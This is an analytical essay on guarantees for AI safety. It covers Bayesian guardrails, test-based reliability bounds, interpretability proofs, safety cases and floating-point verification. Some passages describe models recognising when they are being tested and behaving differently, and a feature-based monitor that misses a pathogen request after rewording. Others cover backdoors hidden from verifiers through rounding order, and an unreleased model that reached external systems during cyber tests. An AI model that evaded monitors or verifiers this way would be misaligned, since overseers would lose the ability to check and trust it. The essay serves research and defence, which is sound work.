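Bengio accepted much of this in the interview with 80,000 Hours. He said the world is demanding agents, and that a separately trained agent might find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. He called the fully adversarial case "hopeless". His solution is to train the agent and the guardrail together as one network, so that the agent never learns to exploit questions on which the guardrail is unreliable. He believes the same mathematics can provide guarantees for such an agent, but the July paper leaves that to future work.

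### What LawZero has built and what critics think

The experiments on LawZero's *Research* page in November 2026 used existing language models. Researchers masked part of a model's internal activity, or added noise to it, while the model processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Since some developers use this kind of masking during training, a model might be able to recognise that it is in training. The finding supports LawZero's worries about ordinary models, but the experiments didn't test a trained Scientist AI.

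Several parts of the design also exist only as requirements. The July paper specifies what rewriting the sources must achieve but provides no finished algorithm. It proposes tests of whether the Predictor distinguishes facts from claims and answers rephrased questions consistently.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero planned to start with a "scrappy" version as a guardrail on other developers' agents, and that the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to it. Fine-tuning an existing language model is one cheap way to demonstrate the idea. The full design instead starts from a randomly initialized network, because a model trained to imitate people may already have acquired their goals. Bengio expects training to cost about as much as it does for current models of the same size, which would make a state-of-the-art agent too expensive for LawZero to train alone.

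*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, an independent critique on the forum LessWrong that predates the theorem, argues that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. It adds that even a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. The second objection is strongest for agents built on the Predictor, because LawZero has not yet published a guarantee for them. The post also argues that it is philosophically difficult for an AI to predict the world without being able to model itself. The July paper partly answers this, because its Predictor has to forecast the effects of its own published answers.

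## The case for trust based on tests and explanations

Most of the technology people rely on comes with neither a proof of safety nor a posterior over theories. Regulators approve medicines after trials, sometimes long before anyone knows how a drug works, and companies release nearly all software after testing it. Even in aviation, the best-known numerical target excludes software faults. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives that target as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil airliners.

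The case for treating AI the same way is largely practical. Exact verifiers can't yet handle networks nearly as large as today's language models, and the Scientist AI is still mostly a design. Tests work on any system that runs, even if nobody can define harm in a formula. When tests leave doubt, researchers can look inside the network for an explanation of what it does. The developer then combines the evidence in a structured argument and keeps monitoring the system after release.

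How well this works depends on how much damage a single failure does. If none of 3,000 people in a drug trial suffers a certain side effect, its true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Rarer side effects show up only once millions of people take the drug, and the regulator can then withdraw it. Society tolerates this because each failure harms one patient. If one AI failure could harm thousands of people at once, developers can't wait for one to happen before they act.

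### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The probability of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np),

which drops to 5 per cent when np = ln 20, or about 3. So after n clean trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that p is below 3/n. Showing that p is below 10⁻⁹ takes about 3 billion trials.

Flight software cannot practically be tested enough to show that it is as reliable as it must be. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that must have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. At ten inputs per second, it processes 360,000 inputs per flight, so it can fail on only about 3 in 10¹⁵ inputs. Testers would have to wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure, or 114 years if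 they ran 10,000 copies at once. A system that receives one input a month, and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't close the gap, because the common ones show up first. In one project that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

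Littlewood and Strigini also apply Bayes' rule to a clean record. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the calculation gives a 99 per cent chance of no failure in the next 10 hours, 50 per cent for the next 1,000 and 10 per cent for the next 9,000. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires either a billion hours of testing or a strong prior belief that the system is reliable. A good track record justifies only a little of that belief. If a development method has produced ten successes out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives the eleventh project an 11/12 probability of success. Combining the track record with the tests helps, but Littlewood and Strigini conclude that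 the improvement isn't dramatic.

Language models are easier to test than flight software in one respect, because thousands of copies can answer questions at the same time. That makes 3 billion trials a large but not absurd number. The bottleneck is judging the answers, which would take one person about 950 years without a break at ten seconds each. An automated judge is faster, but if it misses nine failures out of ten, the bound on the failure rate weakens from 3/n to 30/n. Even a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ may not be good enough, because a model that answers a billion questions a day would still fail about once a day.

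### When tests differ from use

The 3/n bound applies to the mix of inputs used in the tests. If no input is more than k times as common in use as it was in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most k times the failure rate in the tests, so the bound becomes 3k/n. Three million trials without a failure give a bound of one in a million for k = 1 and one in 10,000 for k = 100. For an input that the tests could never have included, k is infinite and there is no bound. An attacker can cause this by finding one harmful prompt and sending it repeatedly. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

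A model that recognises tests causes a different problem, because the inputs can be the same and the behaviour still changes. Suppose the model recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well in those. If it fails at rate q when it doesn't recognise a test, testers will see failures at a rate of only (1 − r)q. After n clean trials,

q ≤ 3 / (n(1 − r)).

With three million trials and r = 0.999, the bound is one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. If the model recognises every test, the trials give no information about q. Nobody knows r for a capable model, so the formula mainly shows how much testers gain by making tests hard to recognise. It also gives them a reason to examine the network itself.

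### Proofs built from explanations

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights and internal activity, which algorithm the network has learned. Such an explanation can sound convincing and still be wrong. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposes a strict test: someone who really understands how a network works should be able to prove that it performs well, using a proof much shorter than one that runs the network on every input.

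The researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each transformer has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, which is few enough to check them all. On average, the models get 99.92 per cent of them right.

The models all give each number an attention weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 for every increase of 1, and then copy the number with the most attention. For the input 12, 47, 50, 10, the 50 gets about 41 times as much weight as the 47, and the 12 and the 10 get almost none. The hardest inputs look like 49, 49, 49, 50, where the 50 gets only 53 per cent of the attention.

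Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation. Each proves that the model gets at least a certain percentage of inputs right. The table shows averages over the 151 models, where v is the vocabulary size, here 64.

| Proof | Growth of the work | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | v⁵ | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
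| Treat the model as separate paths and check simplified inputs | v³ | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | v² | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | v² | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof works because, if one of these transformers gets certain simple inputs right, it must also get the complicated ones right. Each simple input keeps the largest and last numbers of a complicated input and contains at most one other value from it. Checking only the simple inputs cuts the work by a factor of four million and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points.

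The shorter proofs bound parts of the model separately and assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. The last two rows show how much the details of this method matter. Suppose one part of a score is 0 or 10, depending on y. The other part averages 10 when the first is 0, averages 0 when the first is 10, and is always within 1 of that average. The total is never below 9. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives −1, because it uses a different y for each. Adding the second part's average for each y to the first part before taking the worst cases gives 9 again. Interval bounds failed on the two-ReLU example for a similar reason, because they didn't require x₂ to have the same value throughout.

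Gross and colleagues found that explanations closer to the model's real workings gave tighter bounds for proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations found by other means. Such a grade would be useful because the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists as an open question how much confidence an explanation deserves when several fit the same behaviour.

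The main obstacle is noise, the many small effects in a trained network that seem to follow no pattern and mostly cancel out. Unless a proof includes a reason why they cancel, it has to allow for the worst case, in which they add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention weights separately, the error bound they could prove was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

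### From toy models to language models

Gross and colleagues worked out their explanation by hand, which nobody can do for a language model. Researchers instead train a second network to reconstruct the model's internal activity from a small number of active "features", which they can then label in words. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build a compact proof from a crosscoder, a network of this type that covers many layers at once. The proof bounds the error layer by layer:

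error after layer l ≤ K × (error after layer l − 1) + new error in layer l,

where K is the layer's Lipschitz constant. If K were 3 in every layer, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to about 590 after ten layers. For a complete language model, even a small one that writes children's stories, the resulting guarantee is vacuous. Within one of the model's feed-forward layers it isn't.

Part of the new error comes from interactions between features that affect the same neuron, and training can reduce that part. When training penalised these interactions, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63 per cent of the performance that the full set of features recovered, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty. But increasing the penalty further made the full reconstruction worse.

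Explanations of this type can change even when the meaning of the text doesn't. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a request about cultivating a pathogen. After a small rewording, the most active features were about workplace culture, so a monitor based on features would have let the request through. Across nine combinations of model and feature network, they compared the 20 strongest features before and after replacing one word with a synonym. Of all the features on either list, between 27 and 70 per cent were on both in the worst layer. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the range was 5 to 38 per cent.

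This doesn't prove the explanations are wrong, because the models themselves may respond differently to the new wording. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word for 21 per cent of the one-word replacements. To separate the two possibilities, Ladner and Althoff used a neural network verifier to bound the difference between a layer and the network that stands in for it, over a whole region of similar inputs. Training the stand-in with verification in mind reduced the bound by about 90 per cent for one layer of GPT-2. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably survived a rewording. The verifier handles one layer at a time and doesn't yet scale to a whole model.

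### Estimates without proof

Gross and colleagues suggest avoiding the noise problem by estimating the typical effect of errors instead of their worst possible effect. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded their work, has been developing such methods, called heuristic estimates. These predict a network's average behaviour from its weights, without running it on samples or proving a bound.

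The two-ReLU example shows the idea. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal variables, and let

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √2. The ReLU of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation s has mean s/√(2π), so we can calculate without sampling that each term averages 0.564 and y averages 1.13.

In a deeper network, the inputs to later layers are no longer exactly normal, but in a wide network they are nearly normal because each is a sum of many terms. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes the departures from normality with numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure skewness and more complicated features of the distribution.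 Its algorithm carries all cumulants up to some order K from layer to layer. For a network n units wide, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

For random feed-forward networks 256 units wide, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when they had four. With eight hidden layers, they were less efficient than sampling once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues expect greater width to restore the advantage.

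The method could matter most for safety when estimating the probability of rare events. Sampling with 5,695 inputs will usually miss an event with a probability of 1 in 570,000 and give an estimate of zero. With about the same amount of computation, the heuristic estimate came within 30 per cent of the true probability, by a root-mean-square measure. It beat every other method compared, down to probabilities of nearly 1 in 57 million. Because the estimates are differentiable, a developer could in principle train a network to avoid a disaster that never occurs in its training data.

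All these networks had random weights and inputs from a normal distribution. Trained networks are harder to analyze because training gives the weights structure that the estimates don't account for. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They conjecture that reasoning from a network's structure can match any sampling method if one also knows how training selected the weights. If they are right, someone with that knowledge could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. The conjecture goes far beyond the evidence, and a deployed language model also receives inputs that no formula describes.

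### Safety cases

No single piece of this evidence would justify trusting a powerful system. Engineers in safety-critical industries combine such pieces in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It divides a main claim into narrower claims and gives evidence for each. For the collision-avoidance networks, the main claim might be that they don't make a collision more likely. The proof that they never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters would support one narrower claim, simulations would support another, and a monitor that switches to a backup would support a third. A Bayesian guardrail could also be part of a safety case, so this approach competes with the others only if somebody insists that one kind of evidence must be enough.

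Doubt about the argument itself can outweigh the risk it calculates. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, point out that one can rarely assert a claim about safety with certainty, and they expect expert judgement to remain important. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent sure that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses. In the worst case, the remaining 1 per cent stands for a system that always fails. The probability of failure on the next use could then be

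0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101,

about a hundred times the claimed rate.

Aviation regulators are deciding what evidence they will accept for learned components. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal prepares the industry for AI that assists people and AI that collaborates with them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

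In a 2026 paper, EASA says developers must show that the system performs its intended function safely and reliably within a declared operational domain, meaning the conditions for which they designed it. The evidence it expects includes robustness tests, monitoring in service, and checks on how the developers collected, selected and labelled the data. Declaring a domain keeps the factor k small, because operators aren't supposed to use the system elsewhere. A general-purpose assistant has no comparable limit, so its safety case would need another reason to believe that the tests resemble its use.

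A safety case for such a system may also have to cover its training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards. An unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber tests. A safety case that covered only deployment would not have prevented this, because the model had not yet been released.

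### The Bayesian reply

Bengio answers that an absence of observed failures doesn't bound the harm from the next action. Suppose a system has a prior probability of 0.9 of always being safe and 0.1 of causing harm whenever a certain trigger appears. If the trigger never appears in the tests, both hypotheses predict every result equally well, so the second still has a probability of 0.1 after a billion clean trials. When the trigger finally appears, the formula 3/n gives a risk of at most 3 in a billion, while the posterior gives 10 per cent. A guardrail that uses the posterior would block the action.

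But a tester who had thought of the trigger could have tested it, so the Bayesian system does better only if it generates the second theory by itself and gives it a realistic probability. Littlewood and Strigini found that Bayesian and classical analyses of a clean record generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the Bayesian starts with extremely strong beliefs, which they say need a scientific foundation.

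## Whether a proof about a model holds for the deployed system

A theorem is about a mathematical object, such as a function with fixed weights or a formula for a slippery floor. Any guarantee against harm in the world therefore also needs an argument that this object matches the system people will use. Tegmark, Omohundro and Dalrymple think engineers can supply that argument if they design systems with it in mind. Critics doubt that anyone can supply it for the most dangerous uses of AI.

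A proof about a model can fail to show that the deployed system is safe if the specification omits a harm, the computer rounds its numbers, or the world behaves differently from the world model. Bayesian guarantees have the last problem too, since they fail if none of the theories considered is true.

### Harms that the specification omits

Suppose a collision-avoidance network advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away and "strong right" otherwise. It meets properties 3 to 6 of the aircraft specifications, including the one that requires "strong right" for an intruder approaching from the left. But when an intruder approaches from the right, following the network's advice would turn the aircraft towards it. An engineer could add a property for that case only if they thought of it.

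A robustness proof wouldn't reveal the fault. In nearby encounters this network gives the same advice whatever the input, so it is as robust as a network can be. Stable wrong answers are common in practice. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives figures for one CIFAR-10 classifier which imply that a standard check certifies about 46 per cent of the test images, but only 36 per cent are both certified and correctly labelled. More than one in five of the certified images are therefore labelled wrongly.

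Intent is even harder to specify. A statement of the form x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y can't depend on anything missing from x. A parent and a poisoner may ask in identical words which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and a network that sees only those words must treat them alike. Similarly, if a company tells an assistant to free up disk space and the assistant deletes the only backups, a proof that it responds identically to every rewording guarantees that it would delete them however the instruction is worded.

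Ordinary software has the same limit. A programmer can prove that a controller never runs two motors in opposite directions, because the program controls both motors. Proving that a program never damages anyone else's computer is harder. A series of innocent-looking requests might trigger a bug in a distant database server, and the proof would have to account for that bug before anyone had discovered it.

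### Computers that round

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, which can have endlessly many digits. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, and they round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common 64-bit format, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right, because 10²⁰ + 2020 rounds to 10²⁰. If it subtracts first, it gets 2020.

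Rounding can also break a property that obviously holds in exact arithmetic. The SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that the function's 32-bit version falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 when x is three millionths larger.

Errors this small rarely matter to a user, but a proof must hold without exception. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for false certificates from MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just certify it as robust. Then they took the permitted variant that came closest to being misclassified and repeatedly changed its pixels at random, by at most two parts in ten million each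 time, to try to flip the network's label. They tried this on 32 images from each of two collections, with five ways of running each network, and proved the certificate false in 82 of the 320 cases. One fast method of calculating convolutions, which rounds less accurately than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82. A certificate could therefore be true or false depending on which routine the software library used.

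CROWN's looser bounds gave some protection against false certificates. It certified 29 of the 32 original images of handwritten digits but none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard had to design a network themselves to get a false certificate from CROWN. In exact arithmetic, one of the network's two outputs is always 0 and the other is always 10⁻⁷, so the label never changes. On a real computer, rounding can lift the first output above 10⁻⁷, which changes the label.

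A hostile designer can do much more damage than that. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues hid a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits. If the top left pixel is more than 5 per cent bright, the network adds one to its answer, so it classifies a 3 as a 4. The switch is a unit that adds 10¹⁷, −10¹⁷ and 1. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1, which turns the backdoor on. The verifier's solver adds the numbers in a different order, rounds away the 1 and gets 0, so the verifier treats the backdoor as always off.

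Brightening that one pixel is a permitted change, so an attacker can make the network mislabel every image, and the true error rate under attack is 100 per cent. MIPVerify reported 4.38 per cent, the same figure as for the network without the backdoor.

Zombori and colleagues also found a defence: changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The network's accuracy stayed the same, but the two huge numbers no longer cancelled. This disables the backdoor about half the time. In a network where the backdoor still worked, the verifier now detected it for 98.3 per cent of the test images. The defence targets only this trick, and Zombori and colleagues suspect that other numerical attacks are possible.

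### Which verifiers account for rounding

Murray asked whether Lipschitz certificates are conservative enough to remain valid despite rounding errors. He tested a formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues that calculates with exact fractions. For three normally trained networks, he found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less. At the distances people use in practice, his search found no false certificates among the test images.

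Murray then let the attacker change the weights. Adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer, and subtracting the effect in the output layer, changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic. On a computer, it magnifies the rounding errors about a million times. The altered digit classifier still labelled 98.33 per cent of the test images correctly, and the certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000. Murray refuted 24 of those certificates with ordinary images. He refuted 204 for a similarly altered clothing classifier and 370 for a similarly altered classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs.

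A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The usual check requires the margin m(x) over each rival label to exceed L·ε, where L is the margin's Lipschitz constant. Murray adds a separate term and requires

m(x) > L·ε + E,

where E is an upper bound on the effect of rounding, both at x and anywhere within ε of it. (A further check rules out numbers too large for the format.)

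For most of Murray's networks, this only slightly reduces the share of images that are both certified and correctly labelled. For the digit classifier, the share falls from 95.40 to 95.17 per cent. For CIFAR-10 it falls from 35.95 to 16.96 per cent, though measuring the errors against a more precise run of the network raises it to 27.52 per cent. Murray checked the theory behind his method with a proof assistant, but nobody has verified the program that issues the certificates, which is ordinary Python code.

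Most leading verifiers still assume exact arithmetic. Murray's survey of them gives this picture:

| Rounding the verifier is designed to cover | Verifiers |
|---|---|
| Rounding in the running network | DeepZ and DeepPoly, FMIPVerify, QNNVerifier, Murray's certifier |
| Rounding in the verifier's own calculations only | PyRAT, Tobler and colleagues' certifier |
| Neither | α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA, NeVer2, NNV |

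The winner of the 2026 competition is therefore in the bottom row. The tools in the top row also have limits. A 32-bit version of DeepPoly certified almost nothing on four of Murray's five image classifiers, and FMIPVerify's evaluation used images of only 7 by 7 pixels. Covering one kind of rounding may not be enough. Murray describes backdoors by Szász and colleagues that activate only in a particular computing environment, such as one that adds numbers in a certain order. A proof that models a different environment can miss them.

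One could instead verify the code that runs the network. Manino and colleagues gave eight general-purpose software verifiers 912 problems about neural network code, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11 per cent of the problems, the wrong one on 3 per cent and none on the rest, so more than a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. The tools improved markedly between 2023 and 2024, after Manino and colleagues released an earlier set of problems, and have improved more slowly since.

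This gap looks the easiest of the three to close, because the rules of floating-point arithmetic are public and exact. Jia and Rinard suggest that designers can even remove the problem by restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, chosen so that every exact result is a multiple of some amount larger than twice the possible error. Rounding each computed result to the nearest such multiple then recovers the exact value. Verifiers for networks whose weights can take only two values already work without rounding errors.

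Low-precision arithmetic is still a serious obstacle for large models. Specialised AI chips often use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, and Murray's method certified nothing at 16 bits. The gap between the model in the proof and the deployed system matters most when the network's supplier is untrustworthy, as in a scheme where an untrusted AI designs a system and proves it safe.

### Dickson's case against modelling the world

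In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification would not provide strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. He wrote that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can turn the relevant parts of the world into such a system.

One of Dickson's examples is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, or that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to an analysis he cites, software accounts for roughly 20 per cent of the risk, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of it.

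He argued that for some threats, nobody has a model that is remotely good enough. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make anything harmful would require predicting what any sequence might do inside a human body. In 2022 researchers in Illinois simulated 20 minutes of one exceptionally simple cell's life. A body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can affect it for years. Misinformation is no easier to model, because a chatbot's developer can't know who will read an answer or in what context.

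Even a perfect model needs accurate starting conditions. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

Dickson also noted that drones and self-driving cars come with no proof that they won't crash, although such a proof would be worth a great deal of money. If these proofs were practical, he would expect to see several already. He didn't think human-level AI would change this soon, since human experts have already spent millions of hours on the same modelling problems. A buyer with a valid proof would still have to establish that their machine is the one the proof describes, without defects or hidden changes.

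### The replies

Omohundro answered that engineers can design new systems whose safety is provable, so they don't need to verify existing ones. He also argued that physicists already know the laws behind everyday phenomena, that each branch of engineering has formal models and safe design rules, and that AI will soon make proofs easy to produce. When a reader asked whether he could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, he replied that his aim was to protect infrastructure (software, cryptography and hardware) against attacks by AI.

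This is a good answer to the argument from the market. Proofs have been expensive, so their absence from most products doesn't show that they are impossible. It also answers part of the DNA example, because Tegmark and Omohundro proposed only a synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens. A program can compare each order with a list of those pathogens without simulating the body. But the specification may still have gaps, because the list may omit a new pathogen, or somebody may order harmless-looking fragments and join them later.

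The appeal to physics is weaker. Knowing the fundamental laws doesn't let us calculate what a virus does to a person. Even engineers use different approximations for friction, fluids and semiconductors, fit them to measurements, and build in large margins for what they can't calculate. Omohundro also conceded that an AI hiding outside the protected infrastructure was potentially a huge problem. His proposed final design requires every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure.

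The computer scientist Agustín Martinez Suñé objected to Dickson's description of the programme as a demand for certainty. A specification can allow a small probability of harm, and the definition of Guaranteed Safe AI accepts a bound on that probability instead of an absolute proof. Martinez Suñé added that the goal would be a useful yardstick even if its most ambitious version were impossible.

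Dickson replied that for the threats that matter most, only a bound very close to zero would be useful. A 1 per cent chance that a synthesiser makes a weapon is far too high, and an adversary will look for the cases that make up that 1 per cent. He also suspected that a bound with 50 per cent confidence would need a model almost as detailed as a bound with nearly 100 per cent confidence would.

Martinez Suñé is right about the definition, and bounds do weaken the objection about starting conditions. Suppose a drone must stay inside a fence. It flies at no more than 10 metres per second, reacts within 0.2 seconds, brakes at 5 metres per second squared or more, and knows its position to within 3 metres. It needs at most

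10 × 0.2 + 10²/(2 × 5) + 3 = 15 metres

to stop. If it starts to brake whenever its own reading puts it 15 metres from the fence, it never crosses. Nobody has to know its exact position or speed. Limits are enough, and if a limit holds only with some probability, so does the conclusion.

Dickson's objection about models still applies, however. A strong gust, a broken rotor or a false satellite signal would violate the limits, and the bound on the drone's failures is no more reliable than the evidence that those things are rare. Engineers can collect such evidence for drones, but nobody knows which limits to write down for the effects of an unknown virus or a persuasive chatbot, and stating the result as a probability doesn't supply them.

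### Evidence that would decide the matter

The most useful evidence would be a guaranteed system at work in one bounded physical domain, such as drones in a fenced area, with a public record of its failures. The developers would publish the specification, the world model and the claimed bound before the first flight. Investigators would record every accident, including those the specification didn't cover, and trace each one to an omitted harm, a numerical error or a false assumption about the world. Equally well-tested drones without a proof would serve as a comparison.

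If the developers claimed at most one crossing per million flights, about three million representative flights without a crossing would support the claim with 95 per cent confidence. If Dickson is right, the proof would make little difference, because most accidents would have causes it doesn't cover, as they do on Mars. Engineers could redesign the drones after each kind of failure until the proof covered nearly every kind, if Omohundro is right. ARIA's programme was meant to build physical applications like this, but it dropped the planned second phase of that work before any of them had a failure record.

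## Whether the true account of the world is among the hypotheses

A Bayesian system can only choose among the theories it has. If all of them are wrong, more data will raise the probability of some wrong theories and lower that of others. The harm bounds exclude this case by assuming realizability, which means that the true process is one of the theories and has a prior probability above zero.

The proofs require the assumption that the true theory is among the hypotheses. If the true theory's prior is zero, the lower limit on its posterior is also zero, and no positive α is small enough to put it on the shortlist.

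A theory can be in the set and still have a prior of zero. For example, if the theories are all the failure rates between 0 and 1 and the prior is spread evenly over them, the range from 0.01 to 0.02 has a prior of 0.01, but each exact rate has a prior of zero. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by working with theories that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

### The closest theory can be badly wrong about harm

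For independent data, Bengio and colleagues note what happens when the truth is missing. The posterior concentrates on the theories with the smallest relative entropy to the truth. For a true process P and a theory Q, the relative entropy is

D = Σ P(z) · ln(P(z)/Q(z)),

where the sum runs over all possible observations z. It measures how fast Q would lose ground to the truth, in nats per observation. A loss of one nat divides the odds by e, or about 2.7.

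Ending up with the closest theory sounds almost as good as ending up with the true one, but it doesn't rescue the bound on harm. Suppose each observation consists of a flip of a fair coin and a report on whether harm occurred, which happens independently with probability 0.001. Neither of the two available theories is entirely right:

| | Probability of heads | Probability of harm | Relative entropy per observation |
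|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Theory A | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.0059 |
| Theory B | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0204 |

The last column comes from

A: 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.000001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.999999) = 0.0059

B: 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204.

If the priors are equal, the expected log odds after 1,000 observations favour A by 1,000 × (0.0204 − 0.0059) = 14.5, or about two million to one. Averaging over the posterior then gives a risk of harm of one in a million, which is a thousand times too low. A is also the cautious theory, the one with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. B stays on the shortlist only if α is below about 5 in 10 million, and enough further data will remove it for any fixed α.

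Luck matters at first, because a single harmful event multiplies the odds in favour of B by 1,000. B would still be ahead after 1,000 observations in about 7 per cent of runs, but almost never after 10,000.

A has the higher posterior probability because the posterior depends on how well a theory predicts everything in the data, and rare events have little effect on it. Putting the probability of heads at 0.554 lowers a theory's posterior as much as underestimating the risk of harm a thousandfold. A third theory that was right about both would have a higher posterior than A, but a real dataset has many features besides harm, and a theory that is right about harm can still end up with a lower posterior because it predicts one of the others less well.

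If a theory T is nearly right about everything, a weaker guarantee holds for a while. Suppose no observation is more than 1 + ε times as probable in reality as it is under T. Then no event over n observations is more than (1 + ε)ⁿ times as probable in reality as it is under T. The probability that T's posterior falls below δ times its prior within n observations is therefore at most δ(1 + ε)ⁿ, instead of δ. For ε = 0.001, this bound is about 2.7δ after 1,000 observations and about 22,000δ after 10,000. Keeping T on the shortlist is useful only if T is also about right on harm.

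### When more data doesn't help

The posterior may also never converge. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories that are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions, such as 0.6 and 0.4 for heads. Each head multiplies the odds by 1.5 in favour of 0.6, and each tail does the same for 0.4. The odds therefore depend only on the lead of heads over tails, which follows a random walk. Each theory's posterior will come arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1 infinitely often. A lead of 20 is ordinary after 400 flips and gives odds of over 3,000 to one. If only one of the theories predicts that an action is harmful, a guardrail that uses the posterior average will keep switching between blocking the action and allowing it.

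Bayesian inference can fail even when the prior covers the truth. In 1986 the statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman published counterexamples that involve estimating a quantity from measurements whose errors have an unknown distribution. With some natural-looking priors over that distribution, the estimate never settles on the right value, however many measurements there are. The harm bounds avoid such cases by requiring a numbered list of theories and a prior probability above zero for the true one.

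Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a failure in a much more ordinary task, fitting a curve. In one experiment, about half the data points lie exactly at (0, 0). The others have a random x between −1 and 1 and a y that is just noise around zero. The theories are polynomials of degree up to 50, each assuming noise of the same size everywhere. The correct curve, y = 0, is among them and has a substantial prior probability, but all the theories are wrong about the noise because half the points have none.

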